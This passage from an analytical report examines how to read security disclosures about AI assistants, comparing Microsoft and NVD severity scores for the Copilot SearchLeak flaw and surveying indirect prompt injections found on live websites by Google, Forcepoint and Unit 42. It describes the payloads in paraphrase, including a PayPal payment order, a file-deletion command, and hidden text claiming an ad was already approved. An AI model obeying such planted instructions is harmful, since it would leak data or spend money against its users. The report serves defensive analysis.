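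Readers should then check what the researchers left out. Varonis published the injected prompt and the Bing feature that forwarded the data, so others can follow every step of the argument. LayerX withheld these details for Tainted Memories, which was reasonable if the flaw was still unpatched, but outsiders therefore cannot test whether a fix works.

Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products, and Varonis ends its article with an offer of a product demonstration. This is a good reason to be sceptical of words like "weapon" and of claims about the whole industry, but a much weaker reason to doubt an attack demonstration that the report describes in full and the affected product's vendor has confirmed. That vendor also has an interest, usually in making the flaw seem minor and already resolved.

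A flaw may be reported as "patched" when the vendor has blocked only the demonstrated version of the attack. For installed software, the reader can look for a version number and later advisories about the same component. Cloud services have no version to check, so customers depend on the vendor's statement unless the vendor lets them retest. A report of "no known exploitation" is also reliable only if the vendor's logs would have shown an attack.

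### One label and two scores for SearchLeak

News coverage variously described SearchLeak's severity as critical, high or medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the "critical" rating to Varonis, but that rating appears in Microsoft's record. The Hacker News (2026) correctly attributes it to Microsoft and also gives two scores below that level, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

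Both scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much harm it does directly. Microsoft and NVD agreed on seven of the eight values that go into it. They differed on whether a user has to do something for the attack to work:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | Required | None |
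| Ease of exploitation | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Total, rounded up | 6.5 (medium) | 7.5 (high) |

That one value accounts for the whole difference. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/09/2026* (2026) gives the reason for its choice as "User Interaction not identified", and Microsoft's one-sentence public description didn't mention a click. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on the tracking site cvefeed.io, dates NVD's analysis to 8 June, a week before Varonis published the attack. NVD made the same change for the same reason to eight of the 40 Microsoft flaws in its report, so this looks like its normal practice when a description is short. Since the victim did have to click a link, 6.5 is the more accurate score.

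The "critical" label comes from a separate scale that Microsoft uses alongside CVSS. In CVSS, "critical" starts at 9.0, so someone who saw only the label could easily assume a much higher score.

Microsoft's record also contains a third number, 5.7, which adjusts the score because a fix existed and no exploit code was known. Varonis published its prompt 11 days after Microsoft released the record, so the adjustment for exploit code was soon out of date.

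None of these numbers measures how often Copilot obeyed the prompt or how sensitive the victim's mailbox was. The CVSS score also includes no integrity impact because the attack only read data, although an attacker could use a stolen login code to make changes in another account. A company deciding what to fix first should start with the score, then consider what its own assistant can read and whether an attack needs a click.

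### What researchers have seen attackers do

Almost every attack chain described so far came from researchers. In 2026, three companies published evidence of prompt injections that other people had placed on real websites.

The largest search, which Google published in April, used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives the archive's size as two to three billion pages a month and notes that the search left out social media. According to SecurityWeek, Google looked for known injection phrases, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. There were many false alarms because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

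Much of what remained was harmless or self-serving, such as pranks and attempts to keep AI agents away or influence search results. A smaller part was malicious. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that this malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This relative increase does not show how common malicious injections are. Some malicious injections tried to make an AI send private files, but Google "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks" (repost of the Slashdot story, 2026). Google's example of an advanced attack was one using the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025.

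*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, another security company, describes ten cases from live sites. One contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another contained a command to delete files. Others were less threatening, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction for AI summaries to recommend the site's author and mention cows. A supposed attempt to steal an API key also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term for the prize in hacking contests, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Sewani calls the technique "actively weaponized" but doesn't document a victim or an AI that carried out any of the instructions.

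*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, identifies 22 techniques that attackers used to build and hide injections. Its main case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses". Hidden text on the page told AI reviewers that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first real injection reported against an AI advertisement checker, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed checker. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted, partly because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed, so an attempt rated "critical" may have had no effect.

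None of Forcepoint's ten cases combined prompt injection with a web vulnerability, and neither did Unit 42's advertisement or the kinds of injection Google described. The closest case was a page in Forcepoint's collection with an instruction for agents to open a site's administration page. An agent logged in as an administrator might have had access to that page, but Sewani doesn't identify a vulnerability that the instruction would have exploited.

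This is weak evidence that hybrid attacks don't happen. Searches of public web pages can't find a hostile email like the one in EchoLeak, a link sent in a private message or a record planted in a company's database. They also rely on familiar phrases, so they could miss instructions like EchoLeak's, which didn't mention an AI. The searches do suggest that, in early 2026, most people planting injections on public pages were using simple methods and hoping that some agent would follow them.

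That may be changing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting prompts into AI agents. Google also expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. A company can check its own logs, which these searches can't reach, for signs of hybrid attacks, such as links that contain long prompts, memories that can't be traced to any conversation, and outside addresses nested in requests to approved services.
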